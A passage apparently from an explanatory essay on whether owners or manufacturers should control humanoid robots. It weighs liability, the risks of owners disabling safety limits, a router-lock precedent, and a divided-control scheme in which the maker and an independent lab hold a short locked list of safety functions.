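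American owners may therefore bear more of the consequences of refusing an update, although no court is known to have decided such a case about a humanoid. In either system, makers have a reason to record each refusal, and owners have a reason to write down why they refused.

### The owner's freedom and other people's safety

An owner with full control could turn off the rule that slows the robot near people, or strap a gun to its arm. To prevent both, the maker would need some power over every robot it has sold.

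The best argument for giving owners control is that a person who misuses their own robot usually has only one, and the police can arrest them, whereas someone who misuses the maker's power may control a million robots. People already own cars and chainsaws that no manufacturer can disable remotely, and the law punishes those who hurt others with them. An owner who changes a robot's safety rules can also be held responsible for the result. Under the EU directive, the maker would probably not be liable for a defect that the owner introduced without the maker's consent.

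But defenders of maker control can reply that an owner can't run a chainsaw from another city. A remotely operated robot lets someone do harm without being in the room, which makes an arrest less certain. One skilled owner could also publish a program that removes the speed limit near people. Thousands of others could install it without understanding it, and a child visiting one of their homes would have had no say in the decision. Sharing programs this way weakens the argument from scale, although the program would still reach only the robots whose owners chose it.

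Locks also can't reliably separate dangerous uses of a tool from ordinary ones. A robot that can slice bread can hold a knife, and a rule that reliably prevented stabbing would probably prevent cooking as well. A determined owner could bypass the locks by replacing the robot's main computer. The maker's power is therefore easiest to justify as protection against careless owners and copied programs, not skilled attackers.

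Under divided control, makers would lock a short list of functions and leave the rest to owners. Wi-Fi routers offer a small precedent. By 2016, TP-Link had begun blocking all outside software on its routers, partly to comply with American limits on radio power. The company agreed to look for ways to allow outside software while keeping the radio within those limits, as part of a settlement with the FCC over routers that could exceed them.

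A humanoid's locked list could contain the stop circuit, the force limits and the speed limit near people. The maker and an independent laboratory would both have to approve changes to it. The owner would control everything else, including cooking, data and new features. The maker would need a second key holder's consent to disable a robot remotely, except for a brief controlled stop when someone was in danger.

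This is a better arrangement than full control for either side, but only if the list stays short and somebody other than the maker decides what goes on it. Otherwise the maker could call a subscription lock a safety measure. The arrangement would also be slower and more expensive than the present system, and after an accident each key holder could blame another. These drawbacks are easiest to justify for robots strong enough to injure an adult. The owner of a small companion robot that can't lift a chair could safely hold nearly all the keys.
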